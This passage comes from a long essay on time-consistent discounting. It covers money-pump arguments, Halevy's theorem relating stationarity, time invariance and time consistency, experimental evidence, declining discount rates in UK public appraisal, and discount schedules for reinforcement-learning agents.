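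Even so, the two selves are like the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accepting its trade, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both accept than if neither does. When two people are in this situation, we don't usually conclude that either has irrational preferences.

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden raise an objection of this sort, which Podgorski reports. They hold that exploitability is a sign of irrationality only if, at some time, the agent controls all the choices that lead to the loss. The self in year 0 would prefer to accept its own trade and refuse the one in year 10, but it doesn't control the later choice. A self that could pick a whole row of the table and picked the last one would clearly be irrational, but no self ever adopts that policy. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) reaches a similar conclusion. An agent that resolutely keeps to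 a plan escapes exploitation, but the paper denies that rationality requires such resolve, because it holds that rationality in action is a local matter.

Richard Pettigrew, whose objection is also in Podgorski's survey, compares whole sets of preferences. Every self ranks accepting no trades above accepting both, but it doesn't follow that the agent should have had different preferences. Suppose its only offer is a choice in year 10 between 100 at once and 150 a year later. With anchored weights it would wait, and the actual self in year 10 would think that a mistake, since it values the delayed 150 at only 75. So the exploitable preferences do worse than the anchored ones in some situations and better in others, as judged by at least one of the agent's actual selves.

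This test seems too lenient. Someone with cyclic preferences would pass it, because adopting any consistent ranking would sometimes lead them to choose an option they like less. Pettigrew's objection does show that the agent cannot stop being exploitable without giving something up.

Changes of taste pose a more serious problem for the premise that exploitable agents are irrational. A person who prefers apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday will pay to trade one for the other and pay again to trade back. Someone who cares mostly about a career when young and about family later can be exploited in the same way. Few philosophers think such people are irrational. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender imagines someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago, and he finds this more strange than rational.

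The hyperbolic agent differs because nothing has changed except the date. Podgorski uses this difference to suggest a repair. Perhaps someone who discounts in a certain way now is committed to endorsing the same attitude in their later selves, and perhaps it is irrational to endorse, at one time, a set of attitudes that makes one exploitable. This would not make the young careerist irrational, because they can regard their later priorities as a decline and so need not endorse them.

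It is hard to say what "endorsing" means. It can't mean wanting the later self to discount that way, because the hyperbolic agent's year-0 self would like its year-10 self to value a year-11 unit at 0.92, not 0.5. It can't mean believing that the attitude is rational either, since a person might have good evidence for that belief even if it is false. Podgorski admits that the argument still needs a workable sense of the word. The repaired argument would also seem to count against the fixed schedule, because in year 0 the anchored agent has exactly the same weights as the exploitable one, even though no dealer can ever pump the anchored agent.

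### Whether the dealer has to exist

Callender thinks the threat is also rather remote. To exploit a hyperbolic agent, a dealer has to know that the agent will change its mind and at what prices. People seldom meet anyone who knows this about them, so they may be rational to assume they never will.

Competition further reduces the threat. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that consumers in a competitive market do not make trades that leave them with a sure loss, even if their preferences are inconsistent over time, though a monopolist could exploit them. Roughly, this is because if everyone can exchange year-10 goods for year-11 goods at a constant rate, an agent that changes its mind can trade back at that rate and end up where it started. A dealer who charged more would lose the business to another.

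The protection weakens in an earlier version by Yariv and Laibson (2004), which adds transaction costs. Sure losses then become plausible, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. The 2007 result also assumes, roughly, that consumption in one year doesn't affect how much a person enjoys consumption in another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces this assumption with a condition on how the person's changing tastes fit together.

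One could answer that the dealer only exposes a conflict that exists anyway. That seems right, but then the loss no longer supports the conclusion that reason requires the selves to agree. The argument is left with only the disagreement itself, and whether that disagreement is a fault was the original question.

A better answer is that an agent can suffer the loss without any dealer, whenever a plan takes money or effort to start and a later self abandons it. Ahmed's example is the annual gym membership that people pay for and then hardly use, though he notes that they may just have been overconfident.

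### Plans that a later self undoes

Another argument for agreement doesn't depend on anyone tricking the agent. An agent whose later selves undo its plans will have trouble with any project that takes a long time.

Suppose the hyperbolic agent wants to build a house. It must give up 1 unit in each of years 0 to 4 to save for materials, then 40 units in year 5 to build. The house is then worth 70 units to it in year 6. The table shows how much each self values going ahead, counting only the remaining costs and benefits.

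| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of going ahead | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | −5.0 |

The agent saves for five years and then gives up, because in year 5 building would take 40 units and the house, still a year away, is worth only 35 to it. It has lost 5 units and has no house. If it foresees this, it never starts saving, so it keeps the 5 units but still has no house. Only the self in year 5 is against building. The selves of years 0 to 4 all want the house, and so would the self in year 6, who would get 70 units without giving anything up. An agent that uses the same hyperbola but always measures delay from year 0 builds the house, because in year 5 it discounts the 40 units to 6.7 and the 70 to 10.

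The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general danger as a series of decisions that "serve one's large-scale, ongoing concerns very badly". Almost everyone has such concerns, so this argument is more persuasive than the money pump, but it proves something weaker than a requirement that present and future selves fully agree.

A project can survive small disagreements between selves. If the house were worth 90 units, the self in year 5 would count it as 45 and build it, without any change to its weights. Callender observes that a hyperbolic schedule can stay so close to an exponential one that no reversal happens within a lifetime. An agent that cares about long projects therefore has a reason to keep its selves from disagreeing about those projects, but this falls well short of a reason to have matching weights for every pair of dates. The agent might also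 get the house built by precommitment, such as by paying the builder in advance.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that long projects happen, either. An agent that discounts exponentially at a rate of 100 per cent is consistent, but in year 0 it values the house at 1.1 and the costs at 3.2, so it never begins. Some plans also deserve to fail. Callender accepts that being able to make and keep to a plan is a sign of rationality, but he thinks that holding a later self to an earlier one's preferences relies too much on the earlier self having guessed correctly what would happen and who it would become.

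### How much agreement would settle

If the money-pump argument is sound, an agent's selves must give the same relative weights to the same dates, but this is a weak requirement. Podgorski's character Garfield hates pain on Mondays so much that he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on the Monday. A dealer could never money-pump him, because he values a given day's pain the same way whatever day it is.

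The argument also does not show that the discount rate has to be constant, since selves can agree on a fixed schedule of any shape. Ahmed accepts that an agent whose schedule amounts to an anchored hyperbola cannot be exploited, although he objects to it on other grounds. In the draft paper *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, Callender likewise finds no way to exploit someone with a varying rate who keeps to her earlier preferences. Agreement implies a constant rate only if the agent also treats equal delays alike at every date.

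The argument also doesn't justify discounting. An agent that gives every year a weight of 1 is as safe from the dealer as one that discounts at 10 per cent, and so is one whose weights rise over time. Which of these agents is right, if any, depends on other considerations.

### Positions on time bias

A time bias is a preference about when good or bad experiences happen, based on the timing alone. The oldest position is that all such biases are irrational. Parfit (1984) remarks in *Rationality and Time* that even most people who reject self-interest as the whole of rationality would accept that we should give equal weight to all parts of our future. Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls held this view. More recently, Meghan Sullivan has defended it by arguing that rational preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, and that a mere difference in time is arbitrary. The present and future selves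 of an agent with no time bias agree about the future because they give all times equal weight.

Much of economics and psychology treats a constant discount rate as the rational standard, however high the rate. Callender rejects this standard and thinks discounting at a varying rate is often rational. He adds that "pure" time preference is hard to separate from the effects of ageing and a limited lifespan.

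A more permissive tradition goes back to David Hume, who denied that a preference can be contrary to reason unless it rests on a false belief. Lowry and Peterson hold the milder view that some grounds for a preference are neutral, so a person may have the preference without having a reason for it. The money-pump argument matters most to philosophers with such views, because it is meant to show that an agent is incoherent without assuming what the agent should care about.

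Others defend caring less about the distant future on the grounds that one's psychological ties to it are weaker. Hedden and other "time-slice" theorists deny that any requirements of rationality apply across time.

Bradley Saad argues that reason may require us to prefer that good events happen earlier, even in the distant past. He relies on a theory of time in which events become real when they happen and stay real ever after, so an earlier good exists for longer. If he is right, a rational agent has something like a fixed discount schedule that gives later dates less weight. Podgorski replies that an hour of pleasure doesn't contain more pleasure because it continues to exist after it ends.

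Podgorski finds most of the arguments for and against time bias weak. He suggests that the case against every kind of time bias may reduce to the case against Garfield, whose preference is consistent and depends only on the calendar. The strongest objection to Garfield's preference is that it is arbitrary, and this applies equally to an agent that gives year 11 less weight than year 10 merely because of its date.

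## What is given up: preferences that do not depend on the date

Garfield's preferences depend on the date, and so do those of any agent that ties uneven weights to dates. This follows from a short theorem that Halevy proves in the paper reporting his experiment. The theorem concerns three properties that people often confuse.

### Three properties and a theorem

Suppose an agent can have 100 units of well-being or, a year later, 150 units, and answers three questions:

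- In year 0, does it prefer 100 at once or 150 in year 1?
- In year 0, does it prefer 100 in year 10 or 150 in year 11?
- In year 10, does it prefer 100 at once or 150 in year 11?

In year 0, an agent with stationary preferences makes the same choice between payment at once and in a year as between payment in year 10 and year 11, because it cares only about the two amounts and the delay between them. An agent with time-invariant preferences makes the same choice between "at once" and "in a year" whether it chooses in year 0 or year 10. A time-consistent agent ranks payment in years 10 and 11 the same way in year 10 as it did in year 0.

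| Agent | Year 0: at once or year 1 | Year 0: year 10 or year 11 | Year 10: at once or year 11 | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 10% | waits | waits | waits | all three |
| Hyperbola, delays from the present | takes 100 | waits | takes 100 | time invariance |
| Hyperbola anchored in year 0 | takes 100 | waits | waits | time consistency |
| Constant 10% in year 0, constant 60% in year 10 | waits | waits | takes 100 | stationarity |

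Three of these agents each have only one property, and it is a different one for each agent, so no property implies another. No agent can have exactly two of the properties.

To see why, write (x, t) for getting x in year t, and write ~ₛ for "the self in year s is indifferent between". Let t be a later year than s, and let a and b be any two delays. The properties are then:

Stationarity: (x, s + a) ~ₛ (y, s + b) exactly when (x, t + a) ~ₛ (y, t + b)

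Time invariance: (x, s + a) ~ₛ (y, s + b) exactly when (x, t + a) ~ₜ (y, t + b)

Time consistency: (x, t + a) ~ₛ (y, t + b) exactly when (x, t + a) ~ₜ (y, t + b)

(Halevy writes the condition for consistency slightly differently, but the two versions are equivalent for future outcomes.) These lines contain only three different statements, each appearing twice, so any two of the lines connect all three statements, and the remaining line follows.

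Suppose an agent is stationary and time-invariant, and its self in year s is indifferent between x in year t + a and y in year t + b. By stationarity, that self is also indifferent between x in year s + a and y in year s + b. By time invariance, the agent's self in year t is then indifferent between x in year t + a and y in year t + b. The two selves agree, and since each step also holds in reverse, the agent is time-consistent. Now suppose the agent is stationary and time-consistent, and its self in year s is indifferent between x in year s + a and y in year s + b. By stationarity, that self is also indifferent between x in year t + a and y in year t + b. By time consistency, so is the self in year t, which gives time invariance. A similar argument shows that time invariance and time consistency together give stationarity.

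If the agent prefers more to less and sooner to later, its points of indifference determine all its other rankings of single payments.

### Strotz's result as a special case

An agent that uses one delay-based schedule at every date is time-invariant, since the weights it gives to "at once" and "in a year" do not change with the date of evaluation. By the theorem, it is time-consistent exactly when it is stationary. Stationarity requires a constant ratio between neighbouring weights, which only exponential schedules have. This is Strotz's result, which assumes that the agent always measures delay from the date at which it evaluates.

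Lattimore and Hutter reach the same conclusion in a few lines from their own theorem, by which the selves agree only if each self's list of weights is a multiple of the first self's. Let w(n) be the weight at a delay of n years. The self in year 0 gives year t the weight w(t), and the self in year 1 gives it w(t − 1). If they agree, there is a single number α such that

w(t − 1) = α × w(t) for every t from 1 onward.

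Since w(0) is 1, w(1) must be 1/α, w(2) must be 1/α², and in general w(n) = 1/αⁿ. This is exponential discounting at a rate of α − 1. For the agent that discounts at 10 per cent, α is 1.1. For the hyperbola with k = 1, α would have to be 2 at the first step and 1.5 at the second, so no single α works. The derivation uses only the selves in years 0 and 1, so if an agent applies the same schedule afresh each year and those two selves agree about everything, all its later selves agree too.

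Callender complains that writers often shorten Strotz's theorem to "preferences are consistent if and only if discounting is exponential", which leaves out the assumption of time invariance, that preferences do not depend on the date. They can then mistake a failure of stationarity for a change of mind. Researchers assume time invariance when they ask people about near and distant rewards on a single day and conclude that those people will change their minds.

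A fixed schedule makes the agent time-consistent. By the theorem, if the agent were also time-invariant, it would have to be stationary, and its schedule would have to be exponential. So an agent with any other fixed schedule is neither time-invariant nor stationary. An agent with a delay-based hyperbola is already non-stationary, so anchoring the curve trades time invariance for time consistency.

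### Two agents with different anchor dates

Two hypothetical agents, Ada and Bea, have the same tastes, knowledge and hyperbolic discount function (k = 1), but Ada counts delays from year 0 and Bea from year 10. In year 10, each can choose between 100 units immediately and 150 units in year 11.

With the weight of the present rescaled to 1, Ada values the options at 100 and 137.5, so she waits. Bea values them at 100 and 75, so she takes the 100.

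Neither of them has made a mistake about the options, and neither will reverse her ranking of any later dates. A dealer could not use either of them as a money pump. The only reason they can give each other for choosing differently is the year from which each of them counts.

Ada's own choices also depend on the date. In year 0 she would take 100 units immediately over 150 a year later, just as Bea does in year 10. In year 10, Ada faces the same choice with only the date changed, and she waits for the 150. She hasn't changed her mind, since she always expected to be more patient by then. The agent that measures delays from the present makes the same choice whatever the date, but it abandons its plans.

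Bea faces the same choice in year 20 as Ada does in year 10. Bea's discount rate for the coming year is 9.1 per cent in year 20, while Ada's has fallen to 4.8 per cent by year 10. Both would wait for 150, but if the later outcome were 107, only Ada would wait.

The anchor date matters whenever the discount rate varies. It makes no difference to an exponential agent, whose rate is constant, because moving the anchor multiplies all the agent's weights by the same number.

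### Declining rates in public policy

Governments whose discount rates fall with time must choose the year from which to count. The British schedule of 3.5, 3 and 2.5 per cent comes from HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for officials who appraise public projects. The initial 3.5 per cent combines 0.5 for society's impatience, 1 for the risk of catastrophe and 2 for expected growth in consumption, since richer people gain less from an extra pound. Year 0 is the year of the appraisal, so officials who appraise a project in 2056 will start again at 3.5 per cent.

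The Treasury could instead tie the bands to calendar years. With 2026 as year 0, the rate would be 3.5 per cent until 2056 and 3 per cent from 2057 to 2101, whoever did the appraisal. Suppose a project costs 40 million pounds and returns 100 million thirty years later.

| Year of appraisal | Present value, rates counted afresh | Present value, rates pinned to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35.6 million | 35.6 million |
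| 2056 | 35.6 million | 41.2 million |

Officials who count afresh from each decision reject the project in both 2026 and 2056, while those using pinned rates reject it in 2026 and approve an identical one in 2056. It would be hard to explain to the people who missed out in 2026 why the year mattered so much, or to defend 2026 as the year to count from. The Treasury introduced declining rates in 2003, and if it had pinned the present bands to that year, the drop to 3 per cent would come in 2034.

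But successive governments disagree when each restarts the schedule from its own date. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) consider a government that discounts for impatience within the current generation but thinks it wrong to discount later generations for the same reason. Its discount rate is 2.5 per cent for the first 30 years and 2 per cent after that. It can spend 35 pounds on either a project that pays 100 pounds in 40 years or one that pays 125 pounds in 50 years.

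| Evaluation | 100 pounds in year 40 | 125 pounds in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| In year 0 | 38.67 | 39.58 |
| In year 30, rates counted afresh | 77.88 | 75.82 |
| In year 30, rates pinned to year 0 | 81.87 | 83.79 |

The first government picks the later payment. Thirty years on, a new generation discounts its own thirty years at 2.5 per cent and wishes it had the earlier one. (The report prints 77.48 instead of 77.88, which doesn't affect the ranking. The last row is not in the report but follows from the same rates.) Freeman and Groom conclude that a declining rate of impatience leads to inconsistent decisions, even if it is ethically appealing.

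They do not object to declining rates in general. Of the 80 people who answered their survey, 80 per cent wanted the rate to vary with the length of a project, and Freeman and Groom recommend rates of 3, 2.5 and 2.25 per cent for the same three bands. Rates can also decline because the government is uncertain. Suppose the right rate is either 3 per cent or 1 per cent for ever, with equal probability. Averaging the two discount weights gives an effective rate of 2 per cent for very short delays, 1.76 per cent over fifty years and 1.57 per cent over a hundred, because at long delays almost all the remaining weight comes from the 1 per cent case. If the government later finds out that the right rate is 3 per cent, it may well drop a project, but it will do so because of new information. HM Treasury gives uncertainty of this general kind as the reason for its declining rates.

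Another reason for declining discount rates would justify pinning them to dates. Freeman and Groom mention evidence from Stefanski and Trew that societies have grown more patient over time, so impatience may be lower in a century than it is today. They object that this argument also leads to inconsistency, but the objection seems misplaced here because the trend is tied to calendar dates. Officials in 2056 would be further along it and would have no reason to return to the 2026 rate. Similarly, Rasmusen expected his daughter to grow more patient, which gave him a reason to use different rates for different years.

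The reason a discount rate declines can determine when to start counting time. If the rate declines because of concern for the current generation, the count should restart with each generation, but if it declines because of a trend, the count should not restart.

Reusing one delay-based schedule has the merit that projects in 2026 and 2056 face the same test. According to Webb, a public body that does this even as its officials and their ideas of a good outcome change accepts a form of time invariance that applies only to the weights. If officials in one year give more weight to an improvement during one period than during another, officials in any later year must do the same for periods equally far ahead of them, even if they disagree about what would be an improvement. Webb also shows that officials' trade-offs between dated periods stay the same from year to year only if the discount rate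 is constant, so a government with declining rates cannot both reuse its schedule and keep those trade-offs fixed.

### When the date is a good reason

Many reasonable preferences are not time-invariant. Drouhin gives the example of someone who gets more out of consumption in summer than in winter because their mood depends on daylight. His formula for the weight that a person at time t gives to time s is (cos t + δ)/(cos s + δ), where δ is a number above 1. If δ is 2, midsummer always counts three times as much as midwinter. In midwinter the person gives an outcome six months away a weight of 3, but in midsummer only 1/3. The person's present and future selves still agree on the relative weight of any two dates.

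Another of Drouhin's examples is a hyperbolic discount function that measures time from birth. At age t, the person gives consumption at age s the weight t/s. (The fraction appears upside down in the paper, but his description fits only this version.) A 20-year-old gives age 40 half the weight of the present, while a 40-year-old gives age 60 two thirds. The discount differs even though the delay is twenty years both times. The selves still agree, because 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which is the weight the 20-year-old gives to age 60.

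Some sensible-looking sources of weights lack this property. Chances of survival have it, but people often distort probabilities in a regular way, and Drouhin finds that distorting the chances of survival like this preserves consistency only if the distortion has a particular mathematical form.

Drouhin regards time consistency, but not stationarity, as a criterion of rationality. He quotes Fishburn and Rubinstein, whose axioms for exponential discounting include stationarity, as admitting that they "know of no persuasive argument for stationarity as a psychologically viable assumption".

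Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, goes further and questions how Halevy states time invariance. He imagines someone who likes wine now and then but not on consecutive days. They had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and are certain to have some in nine days. They want wine today but none on the tenth day, and when the tenth day comes, they still don't want any. Their selves agree about every day, but their preference about having wine that same day changes between today and the tenth day, so time invariance fails.

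On Schwarz's account, nothing about the person has changed. On both days they prefer wine if they had none the day before, and prefer to go without if they had some. Their preferences seem to change only because the options are described too briefly. One could instead describe each option as a whole sequence of days, including the past, and call preferences invariant if they stay the same when the entire sequence moves in time. The wine drinker's preferences are invariant in this sense, but Schwarz points out that this kind of invariance and consistency don't together imply stationarity. Halevy says he places no restriction on how outcomes at different times affect each other. Schwarz thinks he does, because a preference for "x at t" makes sense on its own only if it doesn't matter what comes before and after.

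This seems right about wine, but it hardly applies to Ada and Bea. Their units of well-being simply add up, and neither has had anything beforehand that would spoil the 100 or improve the 150. They could still appeal to the past if their anchor dates mark real events. Suppose Ada came into existence in year 0 and Bea in year 10. Moving Ada's whole history by ten years would then move her anchor too, and she would choose as Bea does. In that case, they follow the same rule and differ only in age. Age, unlike a bare date, is a real difference between them, but that does not yet show that being ten years older is a reason to give year 11 more weight relative to year 10.

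### Neutrality about time as a case for exponential discounting

The theorem also gives a direct argument for a constant discount rate. If reason requires both time consistency and time invariance, it requires stationarity, and under the usual assumptions about preferences, stationarity leads to exponential discounting. Callender assembles this argument because he finds the usual defence of the exponential standard so weak. He considers it the best case for the standard but still rejects it. Stationarity has little appeal on its own. Someone who never wants fish twice in a row may prefer fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables, but reverse that preference if both sequences follow a fish dinner. Callender therefore supports time consistency with the threat of exploitation, and time invariance with the thought that when something happens is not in itself a reason to care more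 or less about it.

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* draws both premises from the idea that timing has no importance of its own. An event's position relative to the present changes as time passes, but its calendar date doesn't. If its position relative to the present is unimportant, an agent should rank dated outcomes the same way at all times (time consistency). If its calendar date is unimportant, preferences should stay the same when the outcomes and the present all shift by the same amount (time invariance).

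The premise about the calendar looks false. People have birthdays and appointments, and someone who expects to be dead by 2080 has an excellent reason to care less about what they could enjoy that year. Defenders of neutrality answer that such a person cares about death, not the number 2080. To isolate a pure concern for dates, one would have to move the birthday, the birth and all the guests, so that only the label on each day changed. *A Derivation* expresses doubt that anyone can separate pure from impure preferences in this way, and compares dates to distance. Someone who doesn't want to go to a baseball game because the stadium is too far away is put off by the traffic, and would happily walk if the stadium were next door, so distance matters to them but no part of their reluctance is about distance alone.

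The philosopher Steele proposes a way around this, which *A Derivation* welcomes. She would build everything that depends on the date into the value of the outcome, as Strotz did with his birthday, and then assume time invariance for what is left. But this is too permissive, because Ada can move her whole schedule into her values and say that she doesn't discount at all. She is then time-invariant by Steele's standard, and exponential too, at a rate of zero. To rule her out, one must say which dependence on dates belongs in the value of an outcome and which is arbitrary, and *A Derivation* concludes that drawing this distinction is hopeless.

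Neutrality about timing also seems to count against all discounting. An exponential agent with a rate of 10 per cent ignores the date but still cares about the delay between outcomes. If timing has no importance of its own, that delay should not matter either. *A Derivation* describes a stricter neutrality, under which someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must also prefer the red car in a hundred years to the blue car now. Only a rate of zero satisfies that condition. So a defender of a constant 10 per cent can't simply dismiss Ada's schedule as arbitrary, because a strict neutralist would say the same of the 10 per cent.

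Callender suggests thinking of discounting over time more like discounting over space. People care less about some distant things, for many reasons, and no one expects a single constant discount rate per mile. He accepts that the resulting picture is messy. On this view, weights can rationally vary with the date, provided that something about the dates explains the variation. This is a good defence of Drouhin's summer lover, but it would cover Ada only if her distance from year 0 reflected some relevant difference between the dates.

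### What Halevy's students did

Experiments can test whether people's preferences are time-invariant, and Halevy designed one to measure all three properties in the same person. He ran it in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. The students had to come back each week anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort.

Each student chose between 100 dollars and a range of amounts a week later, from 99 to 110 dollars. The amount at which they switched to the later payment showed how much they wanted for waiting. In week 0 they chose between an immediate payment and one a week later, and also between payments in week 4 and week 5. In week 4 they chose again between an immediate payment and one in week 5. They answered the same questions about 10 dollars, with similar results. These are the three questions from the start of this section, except that the answers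 are amounts, so all three can differ.

In the main study, students knew that a coin toss would decide whether their earlier or later choice about weeks 4 and 5 counted. Some might have repeated their earlier answer just to reduce the risk from the coin toss, so Halevy ran a robustness treatment, with a gap of five weeks, in which students did not know that the question would return and only the later answer counted. After he excluded incomplete and unusable answers, 117 students remained in the main study and 59 in the robustness treatment. For the 100-dollar questions, they divided as follows.

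| Properties in the answers | Main study | Robustness treatment | Kind of agent that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) | Exponential |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) | Uneven delay-based schedule |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) | Constant rate that changes with the date |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) | Uneven fixed schedule |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) | None of these |

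In the main group, 48 per cent were time-consistent, as were 42 per cent of the other group. When Halevy also counted answers that differed by a dollar or less as matching, which is reasonable given the one-dollar steps, the shares rose to 60 and 56 per cent.

Only 3 students in the main study and 5 in the robustness treatment answered like the textbook hyperbolic agent, who is most impatient about the present and has the same attitude at every date. An anchored hyperbola fits about as few students, 8 in the main study and 1 in the robustness treatment.

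Time invariance failed for more than half of the students in each group. When the experiment began, the average student in the main study wanted 3.68 dollars extra to wait a week. Four weeks later, the average student wanted 4.92 dollars extra for the same wait. These failures make the usual one-day experiment a poor guide to whether people keep their plans. Of the 66 students in the main study who gave stationary answers, 25 later changed their minds, while 15 of the 51 who gave non-stationary answers kept to their original choices.

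Halevy's explanations involve circumstances that change with the date. Twenty-five students in the main study took every immediate payment in at least one of the lists that offered money at once, and only 4 of them were time-invariant. They may have been short of cash that week. Others may have doubted at first that the experimenter would pay, so they wanted money at once in week 0 but were willing to wait from week 4 to week 5 if the week 4 payment was really available. A student like this has uneven weights and sticks to the plan. Such people depart from time invariance, as Ada does, but for reasons that would make sense to anyone in their position.

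Callender reports that a study in rural Nigeria by Janssens, Kramer and Swart found much the same. In that study, 43.4 per cent of participants were time-inconsistent, and only about half of those also violated stationarity. More people violated time invariance than violated either stationarity or time consistency. Those who had stationary preferences but still changed their minds tended to be short of money after unexpected losses of income.

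## How a fixed schedule behaves over a long life

In year 10 Ada waits for a delayed payment that she would have turned down in year 0. Any agent with an anchored hyperbola changes in this way as it gets older. With k = 1 and the anchor in year 0, the weight of year t is 1/(1 + t), so the discount rate between year t and the next year is

w(t)/w(t + 1) − 1 = (2 + t)/(1 + t) − 1 = 1/(1 + t).

The discount rate is 100 per cent in year 0, 9.1 per cent in year 10 and 2.0 per cent in year 50. In a 2012 post, abramdemski noted that the discounting of an agent with a fixed schedule flattens out over the rest of its life. He suggested that something similar might explain why people seem to grow out of hyperbolic discounting, but conceded in the comments that the evidence pointed to little inconsistency in the first place.

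### Patience that grows with age

Suppose the agent in year s rescales its weights so that the present counts 1. An outcome n years ahead then has the weight

(1 + s)/(1 + s + n) = 1/(1 + n/(1 + s)).

Seen from year s, the schedule is another hyperbola, with k equal to 1/(1 + s). Its weight falls to one half at a delay of 1 + s years. In year 0, the agent will therefore wait up to 1 year for twice as much. In year 10 it will wait up to 11 years, and in year 50 up to 51 years.

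No self objects to this, but all the steep discounting falls on the years just after the anchor, and one can reasonably ask why those years should be treated differently.

One possible answer is that the agent starts out not knowing how large a risk is. The blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains that a reward with a 60 per cent chance of arriving should be valued at 60 per cent of its worth. A survival curve, which gives the chance that the reward is still available at each date, can therefore serve as a discount schedule. A known, constant risk gives an exponential curve. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) considers someone who does not know the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the reward falls through. If that person's beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the reward's overall chance of surviving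 t years is exactly 1/(1 + k × t).

By Bayes' rule, an agent that survives for s years lowers its expected hazard rate from k to k/(1 + k × s). With k = 1, the rate is 100 per cent a year at first, 9.1 per cent after ten years and 2.0 per cent after fifty. These are also the discount rates of the anchored hyperbola. The agent grows more patient because each year it survives is evidence that the danger is small. Its anchor is the date when it was first exposed to the danger.

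This works only if the risk is to the agent. If each new offer has its own unknown risk of falling through, the agent's long survival is not evidence about the latest offer's risk, and the agent has reason to count delays from the date of that offer.

### Horizons that grow, stay the same or shrink

Other fixed schedules behave differently as the agent ages. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, compares them by their effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that contain half of the remaining weight. The table gives the effective horizon for three schedules, with the agent's first year numbered 1.

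| Schedule | Weight of year t | Horizon in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 10% | 1/1.1^t | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Power | 1/(t × (t + 1)) | 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Fixed end date | 1 up to year 100, then 0 | 50 | 46 | 26 | 6 |

An exponential schedule keeps the same shape for ever. Under the power schedule, the agent's horizon always equals its age. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) allows a stricter measure. If the horizon must contain 95 per cent of the remaining weight, it is always 32 years for the exponential agent and about 19 times the agent's age for a power agent with weights 1/t².

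Hutter recommends the weights 1/t² because they do not require anyone to choose a horizon in advance. He adds that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. That seems true of twenty-year-olds, but the plans of an eighty-year-old look more like the bottom row of the table. The power schedule also still needs a starting date. If the count had begun forty years earlier, the agent's horizon today would be forty years longer.

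A growing horizon helps an agent that has to learn. Suppose it must choose among slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. Lattimore and Hutter explain that an agent with exponential weights eventually has no incentive to experiment, because the benefit of learning more would come too late to count for much. It may then keep playing a worse machine forever, whereas an agent whose horizon keeps growing has a reason to keep testing the others.

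With a fixed end date, the agent weights all rewards up to that date equally and gives no weight to later ones. If the end date is the end of year 100, then in year 100 the agent would take 1 unit immediately over a million in year 101. From year 101 on, it values every option at zero, so its selves agree only in that they are all indifferent. Lattimore and Hutter also object that the designer has to know the agent's lifetime beforehand.

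Still, a fixed end date works better than a short horizon that moves with the agent. In one of their examples, the agent can collect a single reward in any year, and the reward is worth t/(t + 1) in year t. An agent that always looks two years ahead prefers 2/3 next year to 1/2 now, then 3/4 next year to 2/3 now, and so never collects the reward. If only the years up to 100 count, the agent waits until year 100 and gets 0.99.

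Computer experiments with these schedules are harder to interpret than they look. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) had a simulated agent choose at every step between 4 units at once and a path that gave 1000 units on its sixth step. With power weights (t to the power −1.01), the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two options, and finally kept to the long path. The researchers detected no departures from the agent's plans. It earned 15,412 units in 200 steps, compared with 33,000 for an agent that always took the long path.

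The simulated agent's early impatience probably came from the approximate search it used for planning. Lamont and colleagues attribute it to short-sightedness that wears off as the horizon grows, but by their formula, the 1000 units have a weight of about 0.16 at the start, so they count for 164, while six small rewards in a row count for less than 10. An agent that planned perfectly would therefore have taken the long path from the first step.

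Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, trained agents on 50 Atari video games. One kind discounted rewards along a hyperbola anchored at the start of the game, and the other restarted the hyperbola at every step. The anchored agents did better in 39 of the games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. A further comparison suggests that knowing how much time had passed does not fully explain their advantage. Moghimi and colleagues credit time consistency, but the anchored agents' growing patience may explain part of the gain. Late points count as much as early ones in a game's score, which favours any agent that becomes more far-sighted as the game goes on.

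### Weights that add up to infinity

The anchored hyperbola is missing from the table of horizons because its remaining weight is infinite and so has no halfway point. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … reaches 5.2 after a hundred years, 7.5 after a thousand and 14.4 after a million, and it grows without limit. Incomes of 1 unit a year and 2 units a year for ever therefore both have infinite value, so discounted sums can't be used to rank them, even though the second is better.

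An agent may also have no best time to act. Hutter gives an example with no discounting, in which an immortal agent can collect a single reward that grows towards 1 the longer it waits. Waiting another step is always better, so the agent never collects the reward.

The anchored hyperbola avoids this trap because the weights fall faster than the reward grows, but it fails if the reward is a permanent income. Suppose an income started in year t pays t/(t + 1) units every year, and year 1 is the earliest start. If the agent waits one more year, it loses one payment but raises every later payment by 1/((t + 1) × (t + 2)). This increase is tiny, but the later weights have an infinite sum, so the total gain is greater than the loss. The agent therefore does better to wait in every year, and if it always waits, it never receives any income.

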